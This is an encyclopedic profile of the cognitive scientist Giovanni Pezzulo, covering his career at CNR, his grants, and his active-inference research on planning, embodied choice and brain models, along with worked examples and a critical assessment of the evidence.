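# Giovanni Pezzulo: career, research and views on artificial intelligence

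## Education, post in Rome, laboratory and grants

Giovanni Pezzulo is a cognitive scientist at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome (ISTC-CNR), part of Italy's National Research Council (CNR), the country's main public research body. He studies how humans and other animals pursue goals, including how they choose between actions, plan a route, and anticipate what a partner will do. He runs experiments, writes mathematical models of mind and brain, and has worked on robots with similar abilities.

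Outside his field, Pezzulo is known mostly for his work on active inference, the theory that an organism reduces the mismatch between prediction and observation both by revising its beliefs and by acting. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston originated the theory, and Pezzulo became one of its main authors. In 2022 he published a textbook on it with Friston and the neuroscientist Thomas Parr. A year later the three wrote an article with the neuroscientist Paul Cisek and the philosopher Andy Clark on the scope and limits of AI that learns without acting. Pezzulo's long record of work on animals, people and robots makes the article's argument easier to understand.

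### Training and rank

Pezzulo took a degree in philosophy of science at the University of Pisa and then a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Sapienza University of Rome. He gives no year for either on his website. He still lists the architecture of representation and intentionality (the capacity of a thought to be about something) among his research topics, and he hopes that cognitive science and robotics can help with what he calls "old and deep philosophical questions".

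The first dated entries in his staff record, CNR's *Giovanni Pezzulo*, are for 2007 and 2008, when he worked on a CNR project about interaction between humans, robots and intelligent software agents. The record also lists publications on simulations of trust between software agents, reading in deaf people, and a memory experiment with novice and expert rock climbers. That range was normal for the institute. In *Research on Cognitive Robotics at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies*, a survey of its robotics work, Pezzulo, Baldassarre and Cesta counted more than 30 people with backgrounds from engineering to philosophy.

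CNR has three grades of researcher: *ricercatore* (researcher, level III), *primo ricercatore* (senior researcher, level II) and *dirigente di ricerca* (research director, level I). At the end of 2016 it opened competitions for the two upper grades in the area "The human mind and its complexity". Pezzulo, then a permanent level III researcher, entered both and won the one for level II. In the July 2018 ranking (*Bando N. 367.183_PR*), he came first of the six candidates who reached the pass mark of 80, with 93.48 points out of 100.

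Two weeks after the level II result, Pezzulo came seventh of nine in the competition for research director, CNR's *Bando N. 367.158 DR*, with 87.90 points. The single post went to the psychologist Cristina Burani, but CNR's board then released money to hire more people from the same list. On 24 December 2019 CNR ordered the appointment of Pezzulo and three others as full-time, permanent research directors, with the starting date to be set in a later letter. He had gone from the lowest grade to the highest in about a year and a half. The flyer for Scuola Superiore Meridionale's *Inaugural Workshop on Active Inference in Italy* (2026) still lists him as "Research Director". He organised that meeting, held in Naples in June, with the control engineer Giovanni Russo, and was scheduled to give the first talk, on planning and spatial navigation.

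On his own site, Pezzulo calls himself simply "a researcher", which is true of all three grades. His page in Sapienza's doctoral directory, *Giovanni Pezzulo*, has the heading "Professore ordinario", the Italian title of a full professor, above a text in which he again calls himself a researcher at CNR. The page doesn't explain the heading. The likeliest reason is that a directory full of professors gives a research director the nearest university rank. This is an inference, but two documents make it plausible, though neither mentions him. *Commissioni di concorso* (2005), a table by FLC CGIL, a trade union for education and research staff, lists full professors beside research directors from other public bodies on the panels that chose CNR's own research directors. Mancini (2022), in slides for Sapienza's heads of department, explained that research directors may sit on the boards of doctoral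 programmes that the university runs jointly with public research bodies. Only the CNR rank is backed by an official order.

### Prediction, error and action

Pezzulo's research relies on a few ideas that are simpler than their names, and a hotel room at night is enough to illustrate them.

A guest wakes in the dark and wants to turn on the light. She can't see the room, but she has a rough picture of it. The door is to the left of the bed, and light switches tend to be beside doors at about shoulder height, so if she reaches there, her fingers should touch a plastic plate. This picture is a generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes produce observations, which she uses to predict what she will observe. Here the hidden causes are the layout of the room and the position of her hand, and the observations are what her fingertips feel.

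A hotel guest reaches for the light switch and touches bare wall. She predicted plastic but felt plaster, and she can learn from this prediction error. Perhaps she is standing further from the door than she thought, or perhaps the switches in this hotel are lower. After a few nights of such corrections, her hand goes straight to the switch. Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain generally works this way, constantly predicting its inputs and learning from the errors.

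So far the guest has only changed her mind, but she can also keep her prediction and change the facts. She predicts the feel of a plate under her fingers, and although the prediction is false at first, she slides her hand along the wall until it is true. On this view, a movement begins with the sensation the mover expects, and the muscles bring that sensation about. A goal is a special kind of prediction that the organism acts to fulfil instead of giving it up at the first contrary evidence. Active inference is predictive processing that includes this account of action.

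The account fits poorly with ordinary speech, in which wanting something is different from expecting it. The guest may badly want the light on without much expecting to find the switch. Philosophers have raised this objection for years, and the usual reply is that "prediction" is a technical term here, covering both states the organism is disposed to bring about and states it thinks likely. It is reasonable to doubt that one concept can cover both.

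Suppose the guest stays in bed and only imagines the trip round the chair, along the wall and up to the switch. She is running the model that would guide her hand, but without moving it. This step from controlling a movement to thinking about one is close to the centre of Pezzulo's programme. His main question is how living organisms, and possibly robots, could develop higher cognition from sensorimotor skills, the abilities that link sensing to moving. He tentatively proposes that early animals had machinery for predicting and controlling their own movements, and that evolution gradually improved it until it could also support planning and self-control and, in the social domain, joint action and communication. This claim about evolutionary history is hard to test directly, but a laboratory can test its consequences, for instance whether people's planning still shows traces of the system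 that guides their movements.

### The CONAN laboratory

Pezzulo pursues that programme with his laboratory, Cognition in Action (CONAN), one of the groups in ISTC-CNR's *Gruppi & Laboratori ISTC*. On the laboratory's page, ISTC-CNR divides the group's research into four areas.

The group's first research area is decision-making and planning, which it studies in humans and other animals. It uses situations with many possible actions because these are closer to ordinary life than the usual laboratory choice between two buttons. A recurring theme is "embodied choice", as Pezzulo and the roboticist Nathan Lepora named it. In their account, a person is still deciding while moving, so a movement already under way can influence the decision, whereas the textbook view is that the decision is finished before the movement starts. The group also released an Android planning game in which players face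 problems too large to solve by checking every option and can compare their scores with other participants'.

A second line of work is about how people act together, such as when building something or playing a team sport. The group theorizes that partners predict each other's actions and make their own easier to predict. Someone carrying a table with a friend may exaggerate a turn so that the friend can anticipate it. The group calls this sensorimotor communication because the movement serves a practical purpose and also conveys a message. One experiment, in which two people lifted and balanced an object together, was published as *Avoiding accidents at the champagne reception*.

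In another area, the group studies the evolutionary hypothesis, asking how far imagination and thinking about the future grew out of the control of movement. In the fourth, it builds mathematical models of perception, decision, planning and learning. Most are Bayesian, meaning that they represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. The group tests the models' predictions by experiment, so this area supplies hypotheses for the other three.

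The newest publications on that page date from 2017. Active inference, one approach among several in the laboratory's description, has since become the shared framework for much of its work. CNR's publication catalogue, *Pezzulo, Giovanni*, lists fifteen items from 2024, including one piece of software, and seven have "active inference" in their titles. The subjects are still varied, and recent preprints on Pezzulo's site cover where people look before they start to navigate, the "Aha!" moment of sudden insight, and limb apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement.

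### Grants

Pezzulo lists seven funded projects on his site. He gives a subject but no dates for the three early EU projects, the Human Frontier Science Program grant and the US Navy grant. He does not say what his role was in the EU consortia.

| Project | Funder | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindRACES | European Union | no dates given | Anticipation, anticipatory behaviour and the mental simulation of action |
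| HUMANOBS | European Union | no dates given | Software architectures for controlling action, acting jointly and communicating |
| Goal-Leaders | European Union | no dates given | Goal-directed behaviour and decision-making |
| Planning and the rodent hippocampus | Human Frontier Science Program | no dates given | How rats and mice plan routes to a goal |
| Affordance Landscape Viewer | US Office of Naval Research, through its programme for work with foreign laboratories (NICOP) | no dates given | How people perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers to a particular body |
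| Human Brain Project | European Commission | April 2018 to March 2020 | Planning in rodents and humans |
| ThinkAhead | European Research Council | January 2020 to December 2024 | Human planning under uncertainty |

ISTC-CNR gives two different funders for the Human Brain Project grant. It puts the grant under the European Research Council (ERC) in its list of projects, next to ThinkAhead, but gives the European Commission as the funding source on the project's own page, *Human Brain Project HBP*. The funder was surely the Commission, because the Human Brain Project was one of its "flagships", a ten-year programme shared by many institutions, while the ERC mostly funds proposals from individual investigators.

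Pezzulo's part of that programme compared planning across species. When a rat explores a maze, certain cells in its hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, each fire at a particular place. Researchers can therefore read a sequence of these cells as a path, sometimes one the animal has not yet taken. In humans, researchers can use patterns in brain scans to work out which goal or intermediate stop a person has in mind. Navigation suited the project because researchers could study the same question in both species. The plan was to combine recordings from rodents, human brain imaging, computer models and robots. According to the proposal, the best AI algorithms relied mainly on reactive strategies and could not yet plan efficiently. This claim about the AI of about 2018 was debatable even then, since DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players partly by searching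 ahead through possible moves.

Pezzulo won an ERC Consolidator Grant for his project ThinkAhead in the 2018 call. These grants are for researchers some years past the doctorate who are building up an independent team. The project's full title is *Thinking Ahead: human planning from a predictive processing perspective*. *Exploring human planning in the face of uncertainties*, its description in the EU's project database CORDIS, gives the objective as explaining how people plan when they are unsure how a task is structured, which actions to take in which order, or who will contribute what to a shared plan. The proposed answer is that people reduce a problem to its key junctions and plan over those.

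The team proposed to have volunteers solve tasks that combine navigating and building, alone or in pairs, and then to check whether this theory or a rival one better predicts what they do. The proposal calls the theory "radically new". The comparison with rivals is more reassuring, since its results could count against the theory. CNR's project page, *ThinkAhead*, names Pezzulo as project manager and describes the volunteers only as "adult human subjects".

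## From anticipatory behaviour to active inference, up to 2018

To explain how planning grew out of the control of movement, Pezzulo first needed to explain the simpler matter of how a future goal can start a movement in the present. Psychologists already had two explanations for this.

### Goals that start movements

According to the nineteenth-century ideomotor principle, the idea of an effect starts the action that produces it. A baby who shakes a rattle learns to associate the movement with the noise, and the association works in both directions. When she later wants the noise, thinking of it is enough to make her shake the rattle.

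The other account is TOTE, short for "test, operate, test, exit". For example, a carpenter checks whether a nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed the loop in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. According to *Information Processing*, a survey of the ideas behind cognitive psychology, the three had spent a year debating whether cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, was useful to psychologists.

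Pezzulo took up both accounts in MindRACES, the EU project on anticipation. In *An Analysis of the Ideomotor Principle and TOTE*, Pezzulo, Baldassarre and colleagues (2006) compared them as models of goal-directed behaviour, and in an expanded version a year later they concluded that the two were complementary. The ideomotor principle explains how a goal can call up the right movement, but it has no step for checking the result. TOTE includes that check but assumes the agent knows what to do when the test fails. The group also reviewed three computer architectures that implemented parts of each account, and suggested how to build those parts into artificial systems. The ideomotor principle is still controversial, and Hommel and Eder (2024) defended the evidence for it against a critic.

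### Rehearsal without movement

Neither account explains how someone plans a trip for next week. In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* (2011), Pezzulo proposed an explanation based on what neuroscientists call a forward model, a mechanism that takes a motor command and predicts the sensations that will follow. The brain needs these predictions to control fast movements, because signals from the eyes and limbs arrive too late to steer by. Pezzulo argued that forward models evolved for this purpose and later acquired a second use. If the brain holds back the command to the muscles, the forward model can keep running, with each prediction feeding the next, as when the hotel guest imagines her way to the switch.

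He extended the idea to knowledge. Someone who lifts a cup has a feel for its weight, but only as part of lifting it. By imagining the lift, she can access the weight as a fact and use it for another purpose, such as deciding whether the cup would make a good paperweight.

Pezzulo argued against researchers who thought that skilled interaction with the world made internal models mostly unnecessary, and against others who thought that the brain turns experience into abstract symbols before it reasons. He answered the first group with a 1990 experiment by David Rosenbaum and colleagues, in which people picked up a cylinder with an awkward grip so that they could finish the movement in a comfortable one. They must have predicted the end of the movement before they began, but this doesn't show that reasoning uses the same mechanisms. To argue that it does, he relied mainly on studies that found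 activity in sensorimotor brain areas during memory and language tasks. Defenders of abstract symbols regard this activity as a by-product.

*An Active Inference view of cognitive control* (2012), a short commentary, restated the proposal in Friston's terms. Active inference already had an overt loop, in which the organism predicts and acts in its present situation. Pezzulo added covert loops, in which the organism suppresses movement, tries out imaginary actions and passes the resulting goal to the overt loop as a prediction to fulfil. He mentioned a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who could not imagine moving his hand without moving it. This is what one would expect if imagining and moving share mechanisms and something normally suppresses the movement, though one patient is weak evidence. On his website, in *Goal-directed action and cognitive control* (2012), Pezzulo acknowledged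 that his approach was not mainstream and that most researchers studied movement and higher thought separately.

His 2017 essay *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing* explains what he gained by moving to active inference. Earlier theories of this kind, including his own, had modelled movement as in control engineering, with a controller issuing commands. This approach did not easily accommodate actions taken to gather information, and researchers who used it had rarely connected movement with bodily needs such as hunger. Active inference offered a way to account for such actions and to link movement with those needs.

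### The body in perception and choice

Pezzulo first included bodily signals in his models in 2013, in *Why do you fear the Bogeyman?* In ordinary predictive models of perception, the brain weighs explanations of sensory signals from the outside world. According to *Increasing Our Insular World View*, a review for psychotherapists, Pezzulo added interoceptive signals, which come from inside the body, and gave them considerable weight because they are usually quite certain.

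An example with invented numbers shows why this can go wrong. A woman hears a window creak at night and thinks there is a 1% chance that a burglar caused it and a 99% chance that the wind did. Her heart is racing. If she assumes a racing heart is 20 times more likely when there is a burglar in the house, the odds of a burglar rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. But if her heart is racing because she has just watched a horror film, it isn't evidence about what caused the creak, and her estimate should stay at 1%.

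Movement can affect a decision too. In *Embodied Choice*, Lepora and Pezzulo (2015) gave the example of a lion choosing between two gazelles. If it waits until it is sure, both may escape, but once it starts chasing one, switching to the other becomes harder. The chase therefore changes the value of the options while the lion is still choosing.

To model this, they started from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of simple choices in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. They added a cursor that moves towards one of two targets, and simulated four ways of connecting the cursor to the evidence. They compared the simulated paths with recordings from an earlier experiment in which people used a mouse to report a judgement about words. In the table, the area measures how far the average path strays from a direct route, and the angle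 is that path's initial direction, measured from straight ahead.

| Version | Link between decision and movement | Area | Initial angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | The cursor starts only when the decision is final | 0.75 | 34° |
| Changes of mind | The cursor starts at the threshold but can turn round if later evidence favours the other target | 0.91 | 21° |
| Preparation | The cursor moves from the outset, towards a point between the targets that shifts with the evidence | 1.25 | 2° |
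| Preparation and commitment | As above, but being nearer to a target also counts as evidence for it | 1.06 | 7° |
| Human participants | | 1.03 | 6° |

The version with commitment came closest on both measures. It also matched people's final approach angle of 55°, whereas preparation alone produced 90°. Commitment made responses faster but less accurate, a trade-off that may suit a lion. The cursor needed at least 0.9 seconds to reach a target, and the two middle versions averaged no less than about 1.2 seconds, even at their highest error rate of about 12%. With commitment, the average fell to between 1 and 1.2 seconds, with errors in 12% to 25% of trials.

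The evidence against the serial version is fairly strong, since people start moving before they have decided. The evidence for commitment is weaker. Lepora and Pezzulo acknowledged that the available data could not distinguish between the last two versions, and they expected the better one to vary with the task. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (2019) reports a later experiment on arm movements that counts against commitment. The energy a movement required affected which target people chose, but the direction in which they were already moving did not. Its reply is that changing course takes little effort in such a task, whereas for a climber it could be a matter of survival. That is reasonable, but it needs testing in a task where changing course takes more effort. *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* (2025) adds support for the general idea that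 movement affects decisions, though a serial model can also allow for a distance known in advance.

### The affordance landscape

The lion's problem is about affordances, which Pezzulo and Paul Cisek made the basis of a wider theory in *Navigating the Affordance Landscape* (2016). They described behaviour as feedback control, like TOTE, but with many loops running at once. Several affordances compete at any moment, and the animal chooses partly by their immediate benefit and partly by the new affordances each would create. For example, a climber may take a poor hold because it brings a good one within reach.

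An animal can plan if it can predict which opportunities its actions will create. It can then set out to create them, working towards a distant goal through a series of nearer ones. Cisek developed the evolutionary side in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), in which complex control loops build on simpler ones. For instance, an animal that can predict how others will respond to it can extend its control through them, as a monkey does with a threat posture. Cisek presented the extension to complex human behaviour as possible in principle, and the evidence did not support a much stronger claim.

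### The work with Friston

A year before the affordance paper, Pezzulo, Friston and the psychologist Francesco Rigoli applied active inference to the needs that give an animal its goals. An animal must keep its blood sugar within limits, but no muscle controls blood sugar directly, and a meal raises it only minutes or hours later. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015) proposed that animals learn a generative model that links what they do now, such as eating, to what their bodies will register later. The animal can then act on a predicted shortage before it occurs. Regulating the body by anticipating its needs in this way is called allostasis.

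They also used the model to explain Pavlovian responses, habits and goal-directed actions together, though learning theorists usually assign these to separate systems. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food normally stop when the food loses its appeal, but after very long training they keep pressing. The usual explanation is that a habit system has taken over. Pezzulo and colleagues instead explained it by precision, the confidence the brain gives to a prediction or an error. In their account, long training raises precision at the lower levels of a single hierarchy until the higher levels, which represent the food's loss of appeal, no longer influence behaviour. This explanation is simple, but the result it explains was already well known.

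The quantity that the organism is supposed to reduce in all these cases is variational free energy, F:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is an observation and s stands for the hidden states that may have caused it. The organism's current belief about those states is q(s), a set of probabilities, and p(s|o) is the belief it would hold if it applied its generative model perfectly to the observation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two beliefs and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The probability of the observation under the generative model is p(o), and ln is the natural logarithm, so −ln p(o), called the surprise, is larger when the observation is less probable. Since KL is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. F is useful because an organism can compute it without knowing either term separately. The organism can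 reduce the first term by revising its beliefs and the second by acting to change what it observes.

Friston, Pezzulo and three colleagues then proposed a theory of how neurons might implement this. *Active inference: a process theory*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2017, derives equations for neural activity from the assumption that this activity steadily reduces free energy. Its simulations reproduced many known patterns, including the brain's weaker response to a repeated stimulus and the ordered firing of place cells in a rat's hippocampus.

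Planning needs a further quantity, because the observations haven't happened yet. Expected free energy, G, scores a plan, and lower is better:

G(π) = − E[ln p(o|C)] − E[KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]]

The plan is π, and E is an average over the observations the organism expects if it follows the plan. C stands for its preferences, so ln p(o|C) is high for outcomes it likes. In the last term, q(s|π) is its belief about the hidden states before an observation, and q(s|o,π) is its belief afterwards. The average difference between them is therefore the information it expects to gain. G is minus expected preference minus expected information gain, added up over the steps of the plan.

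### A worked example

In an illustrative maze, a rat has two steps, and food is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm. The rat must stay in the first arm it enters, but a reliable cue elsewhere in the maze shows where the food is. Finding food scores +2, entering the empty arm scores −2, and visiting the cue scores 0. Learning which arm has the food is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the information gained from answering a question with two equally likely answers.

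| Plan | Expected preference | Expected information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue, then enter the arm it indicates | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.69 | −2.69 |
| Guess an arm and stay there | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The cue wins. Both plans bring the same information, since a rat that guesses also finds out where the food was. It just finds out too late, and the whole difference of 2 comes from the food. The information term matters in another comparison. If the start of the maze also scores 0, a rat that stays there for both steps gets G = 0, so guessing beats staying put purely because the rat learns something. (A real log probability can't be above zero, but subtracting the same constant from every preference score would leave the differences between plans unchanged.)

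Modellers usually turn these scores into probabilities by making each plan's chance proportional to e^(−G). The rat, choosing between the cue and guessing, would then visit the cue first about 88% of the time.

In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) added an account of how an organism decides which of its goals matters at the moment. Their example is a diner who wants dessert. She has to decide how to get it, by reaching for the trolley or calling the waiter, and whether to have it, given that she is hungry, on a diet and celebrating her birthday. They proposed that the brain handles these two problems in linked hierarchies. The control hierarchy breaks goals down into actions, and the motivational hierarchy sets the precision of each goal, so her birthday can override her diet without changing what she knows about restaurants.

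Their simulation was much simpler than the theory. An artificial player could accept a low offer or wait, over 16 rounds, for a higher one that might never come. They acknowledged that the game had no explicit hierarchy. They also argued that information affects a choice only when the plan's practical consequences are desirable, because adding the two scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. This claim seems too strong, since guessing in the maze has an expected preference of zero, but information alone makes it better than staying put.

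### The objection about testability

Critics object that the free energy principle can fit any behaviour. If a rat in the maze ignores the cue and runs straight into an arm, for example, a modeller can say that it dislikes the cue place and score that place −3 instead of 0. Visiting the cue first then has a G of +0.31, while guessing still has −0.69, so the theory now predicts that the rat will guess. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) makes the related mathematical point that variational free energy only measures a mismatch, so the biological content must come from somewhere else.

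Defenders usually accept this about the principle but reply that particular process models are testable. Once a modeller has fixed the preferences, the generative model and the rule for choosing, the model's predictions can be wrong. With the original scores, the rat should visit the cue first about 88% of the time if the cue is always right, 73% if it is right three times in four, and 50% if it is useless. A rat that kept visiting a useless cue first nearly every time would count against that model.

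The reply is sound, but it defends active inference less than it may seem to. A rat that cared only about food and chose by the same rule would produce the same three percentages, so observing them would not be evidence for active inference in particular. A better test would let the rat only guess or stay put. With these numbers, active inference predicts that the rat will guess two times in three, while a theory based on food alone predicts that it will guess half the time. Much of the work up to 2018 fitted active inference to known results, which supports it less than correctly predicting a result that a rival theory gets wrong.

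In *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing*, Pezzulo wrote that it remained to be seen whether the theory "scales up" to higher cognition. He said that researchers had formal, quantitative models of simple perception-action loops, but that their explanations of higher abilities often used the same vocabulary without the calculations.

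## The textbook, the planning experiments and the brain models, 2019 to 2026

Whether active inference could scale up depended partly on people knowing how to build the models, and few did. The theory was scattered over many technical papers, which newcomers had to piece together themselves. Pezzulo, Friston and Thomas Parr wrote a textbook to change that, *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, which MIT Press published in 2022 with a free electronic edition.

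### The textbook

Parr had worked with Friston at University College London and later moved to Oxford. In *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* (2019), Parr, Rikhye and colleagues simulated a mouse that must remember a cue to know whether to respond to a visual or an auditory target. Parr and Pezzulo wrote most of the textbook. Friston admits in the preface that he wrote little of it because it needed a crisp style that was beyond him.

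The book offers two routes into the theory, the low road and the high road. The low road starts from a brain that has to guess the causes of ambiguous sensations. Bayes' rule gives the best guess, but applying it exactly means summing over every possible cause, which is usually infeasible. The brain therefore holds an approximate belief and improves it by lowering variational free energy. Action can also lower free energy.

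The high road starts from the need to survive. A person stays alive only while body temperature, blood sugar and much else remain within narrow limits, so she must keep making observations that are probable for a creature of her kind. This means keeping surprise low, which she can do by lowering free energy. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, an editorial for a journal issue marking Friston's 65th birthday, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to any bounded system that organises itself, from organelles to societies.

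Both roads lead to the same equations, but a reader can accept the low road without accepting the high road. Experiments on perception and choice bear on the low road. The high road is an argument about what any persisting system must look like, and it is hard to say what experiment would count against it.

The second half of the book is a manual. It describes four decisions for the modeller: which system to model, what form of generative model suits it, what to put in that model, and how the real environment works, which may differ from what the organism believes. Worked examples follow, with a chapter on fitting models to people's behaviour. The Active Inference Institute, an online non-profit, has taken successive groups of readers through the book, and many papers now cite it instead of giving a long technical introduction. The manual makes models easier to build and compare, but the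 modeller is still free to choose the organism's preferences, the freedom that first prompted the objection about testability.

### Planning over junctions

CORDIS lists the textbook among the publications of ThinkAhead, Pezzulo's European project on human planning. The project's hypothesis, narrower than the book's, was that people plan by probabilistic inference over "hierarchical predictive codes", compressed descriptions of a task that make its key junctions stand out. For example, someone crossing a city divided by a river would choose a bridge first and work out the streets later. One rival account is that people search through possible routes in their heads, simplifying the search where they can, and another is that they start from a familiar route and adjust it.

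Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, took up the idea of adjusting a familiar route. They reanalysed an experiment by Boone and colleagues in which people followed arrows round a virtual maze five times, passing 12 landmarks, and then had to travel between landmarks in 40 trials. One group could go any way it liked, and the experimenters told the other to take shortcuts. Lancia and colleagues assumed that following the practised route costs no mental effort and that departing from it has a cost at each location:

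cost = Σ π(a) log₂[π(a)/ρ(a)]

π(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, ρ(a) is its probability under the practised route, and the sum runs over the available actions. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now measured in bits. In an invented example, a walker following the practised route goes north 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time. The divergence is 0.04 bits if the walker decides firmly on north and 6.6 bits if the walker decides firmly on east.

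The group told to find shortcuts took shorter routes but used more effort per step, and used it less efficiently. About a quarter of its members came very close to the shortest route possible for their effort, compared with about a third of the free group. People in the free group also made more effort when a shortcut would save them more distance, as one would expect if they were weighing effort against the distance saved.

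ThinkAhead's hypothesis is about junctions, so it matters where people stopped to look around. Lancia and colleagues calculated how much the right move at each location depends on the destination. Along a corridor the destination hardly matters, but at a crossroads it may completely determine the right move. This measure's correlation with stopping was 0.61. A simpler measure, the share of shortest paths that run through a location, did about as well, at 0.64. Lancia and colleagues could not separate the two measures in this maze, because shortcuts usually ran through the middle, where both were high.

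It is also unclear how much of this was planning in advance. Participants set off after about two seconds on average and did not wait longer on harder problems, so they probably did much of their planning on the way. Those who found the shortest path stopped less often, perhaps because they had worked out the route beforehand. Stopping at a junction is evidence that people think there, but they might do so without having made a compressed plan.

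### How far ahead people look

The second experiment tested how far ahead people plan before they move. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) used a phone game in which players have 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid and collect every gem. They may backtrack but can't visit any point twice. Players can solve some problems by always heading for the nearest gem. In others that leads to a dead end, and they have to consider as many as eight gems together. Eluchans (2024) studied the same task in *Exploring Human Planning Strategies in the ThinkAhead Task*, a doctoral thesis at Sapienza that Pezzulo supervised.

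The team recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who tried at least 80 of the 90 problems. It compared these players with eight versions of a simple planner. The first version repeatedly finds and follows the shortest path to one gem, the second does the same with the shortest path through two gems, and so on up to eight. At every level of difficulty, the players' first attempts most often matched the version that looked just far enough ahead to solve the problem. A planner that adjusted its depth in this way also fit the data better than any planner with a fixed depth.

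The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the comparison used the number of gems that players collected before they first backtracked. Anyone who solves a problem at the first attempt collects them all, whatever their method, so they will resemble every planner that can solve the problem and none that is too shallow. Second, the players were more erratic than the planners. When Eluchans and colleagues allowed for this by adding random moves, they could no longer distinguish the adjustable planner from the one that always looked eight gems ahead, which plans the whole route because no problem had more than eight gems. People may adapt their planning depth to the problem, or they may try to plan the whole route and sometimes make mistakes.

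Between gems, players also preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when these were off the shortest path. Of the seven measures the team compared, the shortest path predicted their movements worst, behind even a random choice among the points that could belong to a solution. Preferring well-connected points is sensible because it leaves a player with more options if the plan fails, but it differs from picking out the few junctions that matter.

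Neither experiment included a planner of the kind ThinkAhead proposed, though studies of eye movements come closer. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo recorded where people looked in virtual reality before they set off, and linked their gaze to the choice of subgoals. *Eye and hand coarticulation during problem-solving reveals hierarchically organized planning* (2025) examined how people's gaze and cursor movements towards one target already reflect what they will do next. *Problem difficulty and waiting time shape the level of detail* (Eluchans and Pezzulo, 2026) found that both factors affect how people visually explore a plan before carrying it out.

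These results support the view that people plan in stages and spend effort where it helps. They are also evidence against exhaustive search, though few researchers defend that for problems of this size. They don't yet favour compressed codes over other ways of dividing up a problem. Neither of the two experiments that compared models in detail included an active inference model.

### Two maps for one maze

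The group's models use active inference to explain how the brain works. In *A hierarchical active inference model of spatial alternation tasks*, Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2024) simulated a W-shaped maze with a reward at the end of each of its three corridors. The animal must visit the corridors in the order left, centre, right, centre. Returning to the centre is easy because it is the right move from either side, but leaving it is harder because the animal has to remember which side it visited last.

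The model, which the group first presented in 2023 as *Bridging Cognitive Maps*, has two levels. The lower one stands for the hippocampus and the upper one for the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules. They solve the task together in a loop:

1. The lower level sees only the three-by-three patch of maze around the agent. From a sequence of such views it infers where the agent is.
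2. When it is confident that the agent has reached its target, it passes the location up.
3. The upper level infers the stage of the task. Its map has two separate entries for the centre corridor, one for arriving from the left and one for arriving from the right.
4. The upper level chooses the next corridor and sends it down as a goal.
5. The lower level plans the turns and forward steps that lead there, and the loop starts again.

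Both levels learn their maps with the same algorithm, which keeps several copies of an observation and uses the surrounding sequence to tell them apart. The model can therefore learn that three identical corridor ends are different places and that one centre corridor can belong to two stages of a task.

In simulations, the agent was nearly perfect at returning to the centre and chose correctly more than 80% of the time when leaving it. Van de Maele and colleagues then stopped the upper level from carrying its belief about the task forward from one visit to the next. Returns stayed accurate, but choices on leaving the centre fell to chance. Jadhav and colleagues had found the same pattern in rodents in 2012 when they disrupted sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus. The match is not very surprising, because the simulated damage removes exactly the memory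 needed to choose correctly on leaving the centre. But the simulation does show that losing one message between two regions would be enough to explain the animals' errors.

A second simulation is a harder test because it concerns the kinds of error. In a 2022 study by den Bakker and colleagues, animals had to switch between three alternation rules while the experimenters disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex just after each ripple. The table compares the animals' behaviour with that of the damaged model and a randomly moving agent.

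| Behaviour | Animals | Damaged model | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the correct rule | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| Follows one of the other rules | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Goes back and forth between two corridors | 15% | 38% | 9% |
| Circles through all three corridors | 10% | 17% | 6% |

The model produces all four patterns, whereas 74% of the random agent's behaviour fits none of them. The model goes back and forth more than twice as often as the animals do and follows the correct rule half as often. Van de Maele and colleagues understate this when they describe the proportions as slightly different.

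The group also used the maze to test whether the information term in expected free energy improves the agent's performance. In the ordinary W-maze, an agent that cared only about reward did well enough without it. The term helped when the agent was less certain where it was, because the agent then made a detour to a recognisable spot. Matching the animals' behaviour in the ordinary maze is therefore no evidence for active inference over reward-seeking. A better test would be to put animals down at random places in a maze and see whether they first go somewhere recognisable to get their bearings.

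The model also made two new predictions that, as far as the group knew, no experiment had tested. If nothing passes from the lower level to the upper one, the agent should keep choosing the centre corridor. After the milder disruption, animals that have learned only one rule should rarely circle or follow a different rule.

### Holding a whole plan at once

Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys show separate patterns of activity for the first, second and third steps of a plan, all present together, whereas many older models of planning represent one step at a time. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and Pezzulo, 2026) argues that planning by inference requires this, because the steps can only constrain one another if the brain represents all of them at once. The goal limits what the last step can be, the last step limits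 the one before it, and the starting point limits the steps that follow in the same way.

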